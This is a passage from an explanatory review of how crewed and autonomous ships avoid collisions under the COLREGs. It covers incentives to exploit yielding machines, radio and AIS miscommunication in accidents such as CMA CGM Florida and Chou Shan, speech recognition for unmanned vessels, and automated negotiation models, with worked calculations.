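If q is the chance that the other ship yields, the officer's average loss is 20(1 − q) from holding course and 1 from giving way, so holding course is better only if q is above 95%. Suppose a human officer on the stand-on ship would yield in time in 80% of cases. The average loss from holding course is then 4, so it is better to give way, as Rule 15 requires. If the stand-on ship is instead run by a machine that always yields, holding course brings no loss, and the officer gains by breaking the rule.

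An officer's incentive to exploit autonomous ships depends on whether the officer can identify them. Let m be the share of stand-on ships that are autonomous and always yield, and suppose the others yield 80% of the time. If the officer cannot tell them apart, the probability that a stand-on ship yields is q = m + 0.8(1 − m). The officer would benefit from exploiting them only if q were above 95%, which requires m to be above 75%. If autonomous ships were marked, the officer would benefit from exploiting even the first one.

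A programmer cannot solve the problem by making the unmanned ship refuse to yield, because Rule 17 eventually obliges the stand-on ship to act. If the unmanned ship waits until it has to act, the officer who held course gets an alarmingly close pass. If that pass counts as a loss of 2 for the officer instead of 0, giving way is the better choice again. An unmanned ship that acts as soon as Rule 17 allows is easier to exploit because it makes the pass comfortable for both ships.

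The threat of punishment could also restore the incentive to give way. If the autonomous ship's recordings created a 10% chance of a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed 10 units to outweigh the loss from turning.

No experiment at sea or in a ship simulator seems to have tested whether officers would exploit an autonomous ship. The argument that they would relies largely on an analogy with road traffic, where a pedestrian who knows that a self-driving car will brake has less reason to wait at the kerb. The analogy is loose because a loaded ship cannot stop in seconds as a car can. An officer who misjudges the autonomous ship also risks their own ship and career.

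The closest maritime evidence comes from ferries. An officer on a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that they kept clear of everything because their ship was fast and manoeuvrable. Ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør also give way in most situations, and cruise ships expect Norwegian ferries to wait. These customs suggest that officers can come to count on a ship that usually yields. However, the ferries have a good practical reason to yield, and none of these accounts describes other ships abusing the custom.

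The results from Conceição and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their participants kept farther from unmanned ships. But officers would probably begin to exploit such ships only after seeing them yield many times. Testing this would require putting the same officers through repeated encounters and measuring whether the extra distance shrank.

### When custom and code differ

Officers interpret terms such as "good seamanship" and "ample time" using training and local custom, while a programmer has to choose numbers for them. Hannaford and colleagues asked their 223 officers whether the rules should contain numbers, and large majorities preferred the existing wording.

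| What the rule leaves open | Proposed number | Officers who preferred the existing wording |
|---|---|---|
| When a risk of collision exists (Rule 7) | DCPA of 0.5 miles and TCPA of 6 minutes | 90.6% |
| How large a turn must be (Rule 8) | At least 15 degrees | 93.3% |
| What passing distance is safe (Rule 8) | At least 0.5 miles | 87.9% |
| When the give-way ship must act (Rule 16) | At 2 miles in open water, 1 mile in restricted water | 83.4% |
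| When the stand-on ship must act (Rule 17) | DCPA of 0.5 miles and TCPA of 6 minutes | 83.4% |

Some officers may have rejected the particular figures, but many wrote that no figure could be safe in every situation. When Hannaford and colleagues offered a verbal definition of good seamanship, "not making a nautical error", 84.8% preferred to leave the term as it was.

How the worked encounter is judged depends on the passing distance used as the standard. Its predicted distance of 0.77 miles would not count as a collision risk under the half-mile limit in the survey. But Porathe cites general guidance from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, to aim for two miles in the open sea and one in restricted waters. Even the 30-degree turn gives only 1.26 miles, well short of the open-sea figure. The crewed ship would have to turn about 72 degrees at once to pass two miles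 away. An officer who follows the guidance and a machine set to half a mile could each act consistently and still cause alarm on the other ship.

Porathe would keep the rules general and make the algorithms precise, using large amounts of AIS data to learn what counts as early or substantial action in a particular area. This would bring the ship's behaviour closer to local custom. But AIS tracks show only what ships did, so a system that learned from them could also pick up bad habits. It would also have to account for how custom changes with the conditions. Norwegian SciTech News reports comments from captains and mates, one of whom did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the "bad weather route" that crews use.

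Under Rule 19 neither ship stands on, but the two ships can differ on whether the rule applies. An officer surveyed by Hannaford and colleagues asked what happens if the crewed ship treats the other as in sight and the autonomous ship does not. Porathe notes that fog often lies in banks, so a ship in clear air may be meeting one hidden in fog.

Suppose that in the original encounter, the officer on the crewed ship sees the autonomous ship and immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard, expecting to pass 1.26 miles away. The autonomous ship's cameras cannot make out the crewed ship, so its system applies Rule 19 and halves its speed to 9 knots. If both changes take effect immediately, the passing distance falls to 0.52 miles. Both actions are cautious, but the officer's turn depended on the other ship keeping its speed.

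### Comparing crewed and autonomous ships in a model

Gil, Poczęta and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Using Fuzzy Grey Cognitive Maps in Manned and Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, modelled how crewed and autonomous ships might differ in avoiding collisions. They asked experts how strongly nine factors, including weather, traffic, look-out, sensors and communication, would help or hinder each kind of ship. The experts answered separately for detecting another ship, monitoring it, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. Gil and colleagues kept 29 of 43 responses, giving those from master mariners a weight of 1 and those from researchers without a seagoing licence 0.4.

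In a fuzzy grey cognitive map, an arrow from each factor to the outcome carries a range of possible weights between −1 (harmful) and 1 (helpful). Gil and colleagues measure uncertainty as half the width of this range, which they call greyness. If experts put the effect of communication between −0.2 and 0.6, for example, the midpoint would be 0.2 and the greyness 0.4. The model multiplies the level of each factor by its weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a relative score for the likelihood of avoiding a collision.

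The experts' answers differed more between phases of the encounter than between crewed and autonomous ships. The clearest exception was communication, which experts thought would help both kinds of ship early on, but would harm a crewed ship and help an autonomous one in the last two phases. Gil and colleagues suggest that the experts were thinking of two machines communicating with each other. Experts also expected following the COLREGs to help autonomous ships somewhat less than crewed ones.

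The ranges were often at least as wide for crewed ships as for autonomous ones. Gil and colleagues suspect that the experts knew from experience how chaotic crewed shipping can be, and imagined ships they had never sailed on as more orderly. The greyness therefore measures how unsure the experts were, and is little guide to how unpredictable either kind of ship would be at sea.

A designer could use such a map to find the phases in which experts expect a machine to need different support from a human crew. But Gil and colleagues did not model mixed traffic, and their map has no arrows between the factors. It compares two ships that each avoid a collision independently, so it cannot predict how an officer on one will respond to the other. Modeling that response would require data on what officers do, such as the tracks that Conceição and colleagues recorded, but from many more officers and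 with the autonomous ship reacting to them.

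## Telling the other ship what one intends

Officers can already tell another ship what they are doing through whistle and light signals, voice radio, and the automatic reports of AIS. New equipment adds data messages that can carry a ship's planned route. An officer who receives a message through any of these channels has to decide whether it came from the ship in view and whether that ship will do what it has announced.

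### Whistle, radio and AIS

Rule 34 of the COLREGs gives ships under engine a set of whistle signals for when they can see each other. One short blast means a turn to starboard, two mean a turn to port, and three mean that the engines are running astern. A flashing light can repeat the signal. The signals describe a manoeuvre that has begun, so they cannot convey a plan, a question or the size of a turn. An officer who doesn't understand what the other ship is doing, or doubts that it is doing enough, gives at least five short, rapid blasts.

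The COLREGs set a typical range of two miles for the whistle of a ship 200 metres long or more, and the sound takes about 11 seconds to travel that far. In the worked encounter, the ships are beyond this range for the first few minutes. One great advantage of the whistle is that nobody needs to know the ship's name, because the sound comes from the ship's direction and a light flashes on the ship itself. An unmanned ship, however, needs microphones to pick up the five blasts, and software or a remote operator to recognise them.

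VHF radio lets two people tell each other anything they can put into words. *AI-Driven Conversational Voice Communication for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Kim, Ku and colleagues, gives VHF's range as 5 to 40 nautical miles. Officers usually call on Channel 16 and then move to a working channel, which takes time. The listener can identify the speaker only by the name the speaker gives, and must then match that name to one of the lights or radar echoes nearby.

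AIS makes the matching easier because it gives a ship's identity with its position. A ship making 12 knots on a steady course reports every ten seconds, and one making 18 knots reports every six. But a ship that plans to turn in two minutes keeps reporting its present course until it turns. Officers can enter waypoints and send short text messages, but the waypoints describe the voyage, not how the ship will avoid a collision.

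The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency, in *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022), tells officers to rely mainly on their eyes and radar. Many small craft and fishing vessels have no AIS, and a master may switch it off. AIS also gives movement over the ground, whereas decisions under the COLREGs call for movement through the water. AIS reports also don't prove that the ship they name is the one that sent them.

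### Why authorities discourage agreements by radio

The same UK guidance discourages officers from using VHF to agree how to pass. They may reach the wrong ship, misunderstand each other, or lose minutes making contact when they should be manoeuvring. Even a clear agreement may contradict the COLREGs. Transport Malta's *The use of VHF radio communication and AIS for collision avoidance* also warns of confusion and misinterpretation.

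*Collision between container vessels Lykes Voyager and Washington Senator*, a summary of a British investigation, reports that mistaken identity contributed to the ships' collision in the Taiwan Strait. The master of Washington Senator agreed a passing arrangement with somebody on an unidentified ship. By the time the master made contact with Lykes Voyager itself, the two ships were less than five miles apart.

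This is evidently the same case, published in 2006, that the UK agency describes without naming the ships. The agency says the arrangement was to pass starboard to starboard, which required a turn against the rules. If the arrangement had followed the rules, the ships would have passed clear despite the mistake. An agreement to do what the COLREGs already require is fairly safe even if it is made with the wrong ship, because the right one expects that manoeuvre.

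### A misheard agreement

*MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* also describes two ships approaching each other in fog. An officer on one called the other and proposed passing "red to red", which means port to port because ships carry a red light on their port side. The other ship acknowledged. But the officer who called spoke poor English and had meant "green to green", or starboard to starboard. Neither crew monitored the result properly, and the ships collided.

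For example, suppose two ships are on opposite courses at 12 knots, three miles apart along their line of travel, and would pass half a mile apart, starboard to starboard. The caller wants more room on that side and turns 10 degrees to port. The listener has agreed to pass port to port, which means crossing the caller's bow, so it turns 30 degrees to starboard.

| What the officers do | Passing distance (nautical miles) |
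|---|---|
| Neither turns | 0.50 |
| Both understand green to green, and each turns 10° to port | 1.01 |
| Both understand red to red, and each turns 30° to starboard | 1.07 |
| The caller turns 10° to port and the listener 30° to starboard | 0.03 |

Three hundredths of a mile is about 50 metres, less than the length of most merchant ships, so the ships collide after about eight minutes. Without the conversation, they would have passed half a mile apart, and either agreement would have doubled that distance if both officers had understood it.

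Reading the message back, the usual protection against mishearing, would not have caught the error here. The listener would have repeated "red to red", and the caller, who believed those were the right words, would have confirmed them. Officers often skip this step anyway. *Developing Professional Linguistic Competence in Multilingual Ship Crews* cites a pilot study of marine radio talk in which speakers repeated and confirmed the message in only 58.9% of cases.

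Giving a compass course would have worked better, because "I am turning to 350" has no colour to confuse. Watching the radar would also have worked better, because in the first four minutes after the turns the distance between the ships halves while the bearing changes by only half a degree, the classic sign of a collision course. The caller's turn was also poor practice in fog, where under Rule 19 officers are to avoid, as far as possible, turning to port for a ship ahead of the beam. If the caller had kept straight on, the ships would have missed each other by 0.29 miles.

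### CMA CGM Florida and Chou Shan

*Collision between CMA CGM Florida and Chou Shan* (2014), a report by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), reconstructs two failed agreements largely from voice recordings. On the night of 19 March 2013, the container ship CMA CGM Florida was crossing the East China Sea at about 23 knots. The bulk carrier Chou Shan was approaching from the container ship's port side at about 11.5 knots and had to give way.

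Florida's officer of the watch had turned to starboard in four small steps to avoid some fishing boats, which created a risk of collision with Chou Shan. The officer spoke no Mandarin, but a second officer who had joined the ship the day before did. At the watch officer's request, the second officer had called one of the fishing boats in Mandarin and got no answer. Chou Shan's officer heard the Mandarin and saw a chance to negotiate. At 00:19 Chou Shan's officer asked Florida to pass astern, the reverse of what Rule 15 required.

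The newcomer replied that Florida would turn back after avoiding a fishing boat, which Chou Shan's officer took as agreement. But the newcomer told Florida's officer of the watch only about Chou Shan's request, not about the reply. The officer of the watch dismissed the request because Chou Shan was the give-way ship.

From then on, each officer of the watch expected the other to act. Once clear of the fishing boats, Florida turned to port in three steps of five degrees, mainly to make room for another ship. Nobody had said when Florida would turn or how far, so Chou Shan's officer thought these small turns were the promised manoeuvre. By 00:26 Chou Shan's officer was worried enough to turn ten degrees to port.

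When the ships were just under two miles apart, the newcomer called again and asked to pass port to port instead. Chou Shan's officer objected that this would require a large turn, but agreed after hearing that Florida's captain wanted it and that Florida would turn too. The captain was not on the bridge. The newcomer passed on the agreement but did not mention the objection or the promise that Florida would turn.

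Chou Shan began to turn to starboard. Florida's officer, who expected Chou Shan to take most of the avoiding action, turned ten degrees to starboard, then ordered the helm hard to port and soon afterwards hard to starboard. At 00:33 Chou Shan's bow struck Florida's port side. Nobody was hurt, but Florida lost about 610 tonnes of fuel oil.

MAIB concluded that the use of VHF was unnecessary and contributed significantly to the collision. It considered that officers on both ships should have used the doubt signal. Florida's officer flashed a lamp repeatedly, but not until about three minutes before the collision.

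Radio was only part of the problem, because Florida's officer also followed the traffic mainly on a list of AIS targets that gave DCPA and TCPA but no courses or speeds, and underestimated how long Chou Shan would need to turn. If the two officers of the watch had spoken directly in a language they shared, Florida's would probably have refused the first request at once, while the ships were still about five miles apart. Insisting that each officer use their ship's working language would not have ensured that they shared one. The UK guidance gives English as the working language of both ships, but MAIB's report gives Mandarin for Chou Shan.

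MAIB also asked investigators in other countries about similar accidents. They described eight, of which five involved negotiation by VHF and none involved an agreement that conflicted with the COLREGs. Negotiation can evidently go wrong even when the agreed manoeuvre complies with the rules, although investigators rarely hear the negotiations that succeed.

### Whether silence is safer

Officers still talk to each other by VHF radio, and some authorities want them to. The Norwegian Maritime Authority advises them to make contact early to clarify intentions, and to state their position so that everyone knows which ship is speaking. Even the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency accepts that officers may sometimes resort to VHF, for example in pilotage waters.

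MAIB's *collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026) concerns an accident in the German Bight in October 2023 that sank Verity and killed five people. According to Marine Link, the investigators found that officers on both ships had accepted too small a passing distance and manoeuvred too late and too little, and that using VHF could have helped resolve the situation earlier.

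SuperyachtNews' *Back to basics* reports the opposing concern of CHIRP, a confidential incident-reporting scheme, that the habit of settling encounters by radio weakens the authority of the COLREGs in officers' minds. A stand-on officer may be tempted to call a ship that is failing to give way, even though the rules already prescribe what to do.

The two positions are closer than they look, because an officer can use a call either to announce a manoeuvre that follows the rules or to arrange an exception to them. An announcement gives the other officer little new to misunderstand. The call from Chou Shan was meant to arrange an exception, and its success depended entirely on whether the other ship's officer understood and accepted it.

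An unanswered call may be worse when the other ship is unmanned. An officer who calls a crewed ship and gets no answer can at least assume that somebody on its bridge is probably keeping a lookout. If an unmanned ship doesn't answer, it may have detected the officer's ship and be about to turn, or it may not have detected it at all. The officer may then keep calling and lose the minutes that the UK guidance warns about. Officers like those in the study by Jose and colleagues, who wanted to talk to the other ships before manoeuvring, would probably call an autonomous ship too, regardless of the guidance.

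### Sending the plan as data

A written message stays on the screen, and the sender's accent can't make it harder to understand. In *Voice and Text Messaging in Ship Communication*, Porathe, Eklund and Goransson compared text with VHF voice in a scenario where a pilot guided a ship from land, and found a lower risk of misinterpretation with text. They suggested text for non-urgent communication, because reading and typing take an officer's eyes off the traffic.

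Route exchange goes further by sending the plan itself. Zhang and colleagues describe ships sharing planned routes and intended deviations in a form that both people and software can use. Suppose a machine controls the give-way ship in the worked encounter and plans to turn 30 degrees to starboard in two minutes. Until the turn, AIS and radar would show the stand-on officer an expected passing distance of 0.77 miles. A route message would immediately show the planned turn and the resulting passing distance of 1.15 miles. The officer would not have to wonder whether the machine had noticed the stand-on ship, and would have less reason to manoeuvre early.

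The equipment for such messages is the VHF data exchange system, or VDES. DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications, Search and Rescue* lists its four parts: AIS itself, a channel for short messages in set formats, two-way data exchange directly by radio, and two-way data exchange by satellite. IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026), adopted on 21 May, allows ships to carry VDES in place of AIS from 1 January 2028. The change will not take effect if more than a third of governments, or governments with half the world's merchant tonnage, object by 1 July 2027.

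The amendment does not require any ship to send its route. It requires the same information whether a ship uses AIS or VDES: identity, type, position, course, speed, navigational status and other safety-related information. Fitting VDES is also voluntary, as DNV notes. From 2028, an autonomous ship could therefore broadcast its planned turn to an officer whose ship has only AIS and cannot receive it. For some years, designers will have to assume that the officer on the other ship sees only the basic report.

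A shared route can also mislead. The voyage plan may run straight through the other ship's position, because whoever drew it did not know that ship would be there. The officer needs to know whether the line on the screen is the voyage plan or the manoeuvre the machine has just chosen, and how old it is.

### The right ship and a reliable promise

According to IMO (2026), VDES adds authentication, which should reduce spoofing (sending false signals that seem to come from a genuine ship). Authentication would have helped the master of Washington Senator, who was talking to the wrong ship, but not Chou Shan's officer, who knew which ship had answered.

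An officer can know who sent a message without knowing whether the sender means it and can carry it out. If 2% of intent messages are forgeries that never come true, and ships fail to carry out 10% of the manoeuvres they genuinely announce, an officer who relies on every message will be wrong 11.8% of the time. Perfect authentication would reduce this only to 10%.

In most of the remaining failures, the ship would probably be unable to do what it announced. It may announce a turn and then detect a fishing boat in the way, or its steering may fail. Its own data may also be wrong. If somebody has deceived its satellite receiver, the ship will broadcast a false position with valid authentication. Radar is a useful check because it measures the ship's movement without using anything the ship sends.

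Sincerity matters even when software sends the messages, because the ship's owner may want to deceive. An owner who wanted other ships to keep away could set the system to announce that the ship was unable to turn, whether or not that was true. Such an announcement is easy to make, and an officer on a nearby ship could hardly disprove it in a few minutes. Authentication might help indirectly if the messages carry a digital signature and somebody keeps them. The owner could not then deny having sent them, and a regulator could compare a ship's announcements with its tracks over many voyages.

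An officer in the middle of an encounter cannot make that comparison, but can treat the message as a prediction with a deadline. If the autonomous ship has announced a turn in two minutes and radar shows no turn after three, the stand-on officer has better grounds for acting under Rule 17 than if it had sent no message, because the announcement set a time after which its failure to turn was apparent.

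### Answering a call with nobody on board

The simplest way for an unmanned ship to answer a voice call is to pass it to a remote operator. The operator has to notice the call, find the caller on the display and understand the encounter before saying anything useful. Early in the worked encounter, waiting a minute for an answer would make little difference to the officer. But by the second call between Florida and Chou Shan, the ships were less than two miles apart and closing at more than four tenths of a mile a minute.

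Before the German Bight collision, traffic controllers ashore were using a radio channel on which the two ships could not hear each other, so an assistant had to pass messages between them. gCaptain's *Fatal German Bight ship collision was wholly avoidable MAIB says* reports that relaying messages used up critical seconds. Operators of remotely controlled ships often decide on a manoeuvre without contacting nearby ships, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a source of misunderstanding.

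Alternatively, software could listen and reply. The first obstacle is recognising the words. Researchers measure recognition errors by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. The figures in the table all come from versions of Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model.

| Speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Korean, spoken into a microphone and filtered to resemble VHF | 8.2% |
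| Synthetic distress calls with medium radio noise | 29.6% |
| Synthetic distress calls with heavy radio noise | 36.2% |
| Irish Coast Guard radio, standard model | 62.8% |
| Irish Coast Guard radio, after further training | 28.1% |

The Korean result is from Kim and colleagues, and the distress calls are from *SeaAlert* (Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026). The Irish figures, from *Parameter-Efficient finetuning of ASR models for maritime radio communications in Ireland* (2026), are probably the best guide to performance on real radio traffic. The researchers more than halved the error rate with only two hours of labelled recordings, so much more improvement may be possible.

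Suppose a request to pass contains five words that the machine must get right. If errors were independent, it would get all five right 65% of the time at the Korean error rate and 19% at the lower of the Irish rates. Real errors cluster, and short common words such as "port" may be easier than average to recognize.

Names are harder to recognize correctly. In one example from Atia and colleagues, medium noise turned "MV Ocean Voyager" into "Motive Solution Voyager" and cut two digits from its call sign. *AI Meets Maritime Training* (2025) also reports frequent mistakes with ports and locations. A machine that gets names wrong may miss a call meant for it, or answer one meant for another ship, as the people on Washington Senator's bridge did.

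Training also helps with this. *Refining maritime Automatic Speech Recognition by leveraging synthetic speech* used synthetic speech to prepare a model for Hamburg's port radio, which increased the model's recall of ship names by 41.57%. If officers stated their position, as the Norwegian authority advises, a machine could match it to a radar echo without understanding the ship's name. In the Ocean Voyager example, the latitude and longitude came through correctly at both noise levels. Moving from analogue to digital voice radio may help too, and an IMO sub-committee agreed on a scheme for this in June 2026, according to DNV's *The IMO sub-committee on navigation, communications, search and rescue (NCSR 13)*.

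After transcribing a call, the system built by Kim and colleagues looks for the most similar of its prepared radio scenarios. A small language model then combines that scenario with AIS data to compose a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Transcribing a ten-second call took 0.4 seconds and finding the scenario took about four seconds, which is probably faster than most remote operators could manage. The replies suited the situation in 96.3% of tests. But the system made more mistakes with requests outside its scenarios, and Kim and colleagues warn that real radio talk, which often departs from the standard phrases, could cause "significant confusion". A larger and newer language model would probably cope better with unusual wording.

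An autonomous ship that can talk would not necessarily be more trustworthy. In *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Hodne, Skåden and colleagues tested such a ship in a simulator. Its answers were coherent, but the results indicated that talking to it was less trustworthy than talking to a human officer. The voice lacked intonation, and the system seemed unable to collaborate. It also had no connection to the software that navigated the ship, so some of its answers were wrong.

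That missing connection left the talking system much like the newcomer on Florida's bridge, who could make agreements by radio but did not decide where the ship went. A more fluent voice would make this problem worse, since an officer is more likely to act on a promise that sounds competent. To avoid the problem, designers would have to restrict the speech system to announcing manoeuvres that the navigation system has already chosen, and to agreeing to requests that the navigation system has already checked and adopted. It could pass anything else to a person. Nakilcioglu (2025), in *From Voice to Mutual Understanding*, proposes a design with graded levels of autonomy for radio and human supervision, but has not yet tested it.

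RINA's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice* describes a project, backed by Britain's Ministry of Defence, in which the company Marine AI will use a language model to let an uncrewed vessel talk to other craft off Plymouth and Portsmouth. The sea trial is under way or in preparation. Master mariners will assess the vessel's replies, according to SWZ|Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025). They would also need to compare each reply with what the vessel did next to judge whether other officers could rely on it.

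## Bargaining over who turns and by how much

An intent message only gives information, so the officer who receives it doesn't need to answer. When one ship requests an action from the other, the receiving officer can agree or refuse. In a negotiation, the officer can also propose something different, so one ship's action depends on what the other accepts. Negotiating takes more messages and puts both ships at greater risk if one misunderstands or doesn't do what it agreed to.

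Engineers have been trying to automate such negotiations for about twenty years. They have focused mainly on encounters where the COLREGs require one ship to do all the manoeuvring, or don't settle which ship should act.

### When following the rules costs too much

In *Enabling Vessel Collision-Avoidance Expert Systems to Negotiate* (2006), Hu, Shi and colleagues proposed that ships should bargain when obeying the COLREGs would place too great a burden on the give-way ship. They measure this burden in degrees of turn, and slowing down by one engine setting can count as much as a turn of 90 degrees or more.

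The give-way ship's system first works out the least burdensome safe manoeuvre it could make alone. If this is still too burdensome, the system contacts the stand-on ship. It can send a proposal, which is a complete plan for the stand-on ship to accept or reject, or a request, which has question marks where the stand-on ship should fill in its own manoeuvre.

In its first request, the give-way ship offers to remove only part of the collision risk itself. If λ is that part, T the time allowed for talks and β a measure of how readily it concedes, its share after a time t is

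λ + (1 − λ)(t/T)^(1/β).

In the simulations λ was 0.3 and β was 1, so the share of the turn that the give-way ship offered to make rose steadily from 30% to 100% by the deadline. The COLREGs already required it to make the whole turn.

Hu and colleagues use "benevolence" to mean a group of settings that determine whether and how much the stand-on ship helps. These settings form a formula that favours large ships, whereas Mayer and colleagues used the word to mean goodwill. In the simulations, the stand-on ship did not negotiate with ships of less than half its tonnage, and it took a larger share of the turning when the other ship was heavier.

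In the first of five simulated encounters, the give-way ship would have had to turn 72 degrees alone. After negotiation, it turned 36 degrees and the stand-on ship turned 22. Hu and colleagues report a saving of 29.6%, although total turning fell by only 19%. Their figure is higher because they count each degree turned by the stand-on ship as two thirds of a degree, since that ship was a third lighter.

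The other savings ranged from 52.4% to 100%. In the encounter with the 100% saving, a ship avoided having to reverse its course by speeding up from 5 to 10 knots, which has zero cost in the model.

A give-way ship can also ask for permission to break the COLREGs. In the simulations, the stand-on ship would agree if the cost of obeying them was more than twice the cost of breaking them. In the second encounter, the two ships turned 17 and 9 degrees to port, whereas the give-way ship acting alone would have turned 71 degrees to starboard. Rule 17 discourages the stand-on ship's turn to port because the other ship was on its port side.

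Both negotiators in these simulations were programs using the same method, so neither had to allow for a human on the other ship misunderstanding the request or failing to carry out the plan. A sequel, *Planned Route Based Negotiation for Collision Avoidance Between Vessels*, also takes the ships' planned routes into account.

### Leaving half the work to the other ship

*Unmanned Ship Collision Avoidance Action Plan Deduction Method under Man–Machine Interactive Negotiation* (2024), from Shanghai Maritime University, describes a method for negotiation between an unmanned ship and a crewed one. After each round, the unmanned ship's system works out the manoeuvres that would follow, so that both sides understand what they are agreeing to.

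The system has two parts. The first is a finite state machine, a list of situations with rules for moving between them. It sorts each encounter into one of ten states by the other ship's bearing and the difference between the two courses, and the state limits which way the unmanned ship may turn. The second part uses a reciprocal velocity obstacle to choose the new velocity.

The ordinary velocity obstacle method assumes that the other ship will keep its velocity, so a ship with velocity **v** that needs to avoid a collision has to switch fully to some safe velocity **s**. In the reciprocal version, the ship makes only half the change by adopting the average, (**v** + **s**)/2, which works if the other ship makes the other half. With the ordinary version, two ships that both make the full change find the way clear, turn back and then have to avoid each other again. The reciprocal version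 also prevents this.

An officer on a crewed ship might not share the effort, and an officer on a stand-on ship is at first forbidden to. Suppose a machine controls the give-way ship in the worked encounter and would need to turn 30 degrees to pass at its target distance of 1.26 nautical miles. Under the reciprocal rule, it turns 15. The stand-on officer holds course, as Rule 17 requires, and the ships are now due to pass about a mile apart. If the machine recalculates every minute, it next turns about eight degrees, then five, then three, making the series of small course changes that Rule 8 warns against.

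The Shanghai method can also start late. It lets the unmanned ship carry on until the other ship is within 12 times the unmanned ship's length. For a 200-metre ship that is 1.3 miles, which the ships in the worked encounter reach only after six minutes.

In one comparison, the state machine clearly helped. The unmanned ship turned to port when it used the reciprocal calculation alone, because that was the smallest turn available, but it turned to starboard, as a crew would expect, once the state machine was added. In one of the head-on tests, however, the complete system turned to port after a supposed agreement with the crewed ship. The paper describes this as complying with the COLREGs, although Rule 14 requires a turn to starboard.

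To keep the simulation model simple, the researchers also left out the rounds of negotiation and calculated only the manoeuvres that might follow from them. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a person and a machine could reach agreement.

### Six offers about one turn

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated the negotiation in *A negotiation method for cooperative collision avoidance between ships*. In their main test, which uses the positions and speeds of the worked encounter, the crewed ship has to give way but does nothing. The autonomous ship could turn away by itself, but to stay on its own route, it first tries to get the crewed ship to turn.

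Each message combines one of eleven verbs, such as Verify, Advise, Disagree or Accept, with details such as the direction and size of a turn. The autonomous ship opens the talks by asking the crewed ship to confirm that this is a crossing in which the crewed ship gives way. The two then exchange offers about how far the crewed ship should turn to starboard. The table adds the passing distance that would result from each turn if the crewed ship made it instantly at the start of the encounter.

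| Round | Autonomous ship | Crewed ship | Passing distances (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advise 40.6° | Disagree, 30° | 1.45 and 1.26 |
| 2 | Inform 37° | Disagree, 33° | 1.38 and 1.31 |
| 3 | Request 35° | Accept 35° | 1.35 |

The autonomous ship uses more insistent verbs as it demands less, because Wang and colleagues wanted the wording to show that time was running out.

To decide how to respond, the autonomous ship rates each turn by its utility, a number from 0 to 1. For the autonomous ship this is one minus the collision risk that would remain after the turn. The risk has a part for distance and a part for time. The distance part is 1 if the ships would pass within a mile and 0 if they would pass more than two miles apart. For a DCPA of d miles in between, it is

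1 / (1 + e^(16(d − 1.5))).

The time part falls similarly as the TCPA increases from 6 to 18 minutes. On the distance curve, passing at 1.26 miles scores 0.98, almost as bad as passing at one mile, while 1.45 miles scores about 0.70. The autonomous ship therefore rates a turn of 30 degrees very differently from one of 40.6 degrees.

The autonomous ship can't see the preferences of the crewed ship's officer, so it estimates them. The key quantity is the officer's reserve value, the least favourable proposal the officer would still accept. Wang and colleagues define this for a give-way ship as the smallest acceptable turn, but in their calculation it is the largest turn the officer would agree to.

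Before the talks, the autonomous ship assigns a probability to each possible reserve value. Wang and colleagues based these probabilities on a doctoral thesis from 2000, records of ships' tracks and the opinions of captains. The ship's initial estimate is the average, 35.1 degrees. When the captain offers 30 degrees, the ship updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each one by the chance that an officer with that reserve value would offer 30 degrees, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

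| Possible reserve value | Probability before the offer | Chance of offering 30° | Probability after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 20° | 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 30° | 35% | 5% | 9.0% |
| 40° | 30% | 45% | 69.8% |
| 50° | 10% | 30% | 15.5% |
| 60° | 5% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 70° | 2% | 5% | 0.5% |

The new average is 40.8 degrees. The offer was smaller than the original estimate but still raised it, because the third column assumes that officers open well below their limit. If an officer instead offered the largest turn they were willing to make, these figures would overestimate their limit by ten degrees.

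### Which ship should have conceded

The decision about who gives ground follows a rule named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen. For each ship, one calculates

(utility of its own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) / (utility of its own proposal − utility of failure).

A low value means that the ship would lose little by accepting the other's proposal compared with what it would lose if the negotiation failed. That ship has less reason to risk failure, so it concedes. Wang and colleagues give failure a utility of 0, and in the first round they give each ship's own proposal a utility of 1.

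In the model, the officer's utility falls in a straight line from 1 at the captain's offer of 30 degrees to 0.6 at the estimated reserve value of 40.8. Turning 40.6 degrees is therefore worth 0.61 to the crewed ship, so its value under Zeuthen's rule is 1 − 0.61, or 0.39. The other utility in the calculation, 0.13, must be what the captain's 30-degree turn is worth to the autonomous ship, whose value is therefore 1 − 0.13, or 0.87.

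Wang and colleagues report these values the other way round, 0.39 for the autonomous ship and 0.87 for the crewed one, and conclude that the autonomous ship must concede. By their own definitions, the crewed ship had less to lose and should have conceded first. Calculating the autonomous ship's utilities directly from the risk formula, again for an instantaneous turn, gives it about 0.5, still above the crewed ship's 0.39.

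The second-round figures, 0.23 for the autonomous ship and 0.58 for the crewed one, are probably reversed as well, because a line through the captain's second offer and the updated reserve value gives about 0.20 for the crewed ship.

The mistake doesn't make the agreed turn unsafe, but the example no longer shows Zeuthen's rule producing a compromise, because the autonomous ship conceded when the rule required it to hold its demand. Holding its demand also made sense by the ship's own estimate that the officer would accept up to 40.8 degrees, since it had opened at 40.6.

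Separate rules set the size of each concession. The autonomous ship gives up a third of the gap between the two offers after the first round and half of what remains after the second, and it accepts the officer's offer once the gap is a fifth of its original size or less. An officer who knew these rules would start with a low offer. If the captain had offered 20 degrees and kept to that offer, the first two concessions would have brought the autonomous ship down from 40.6 degrees to about 27.

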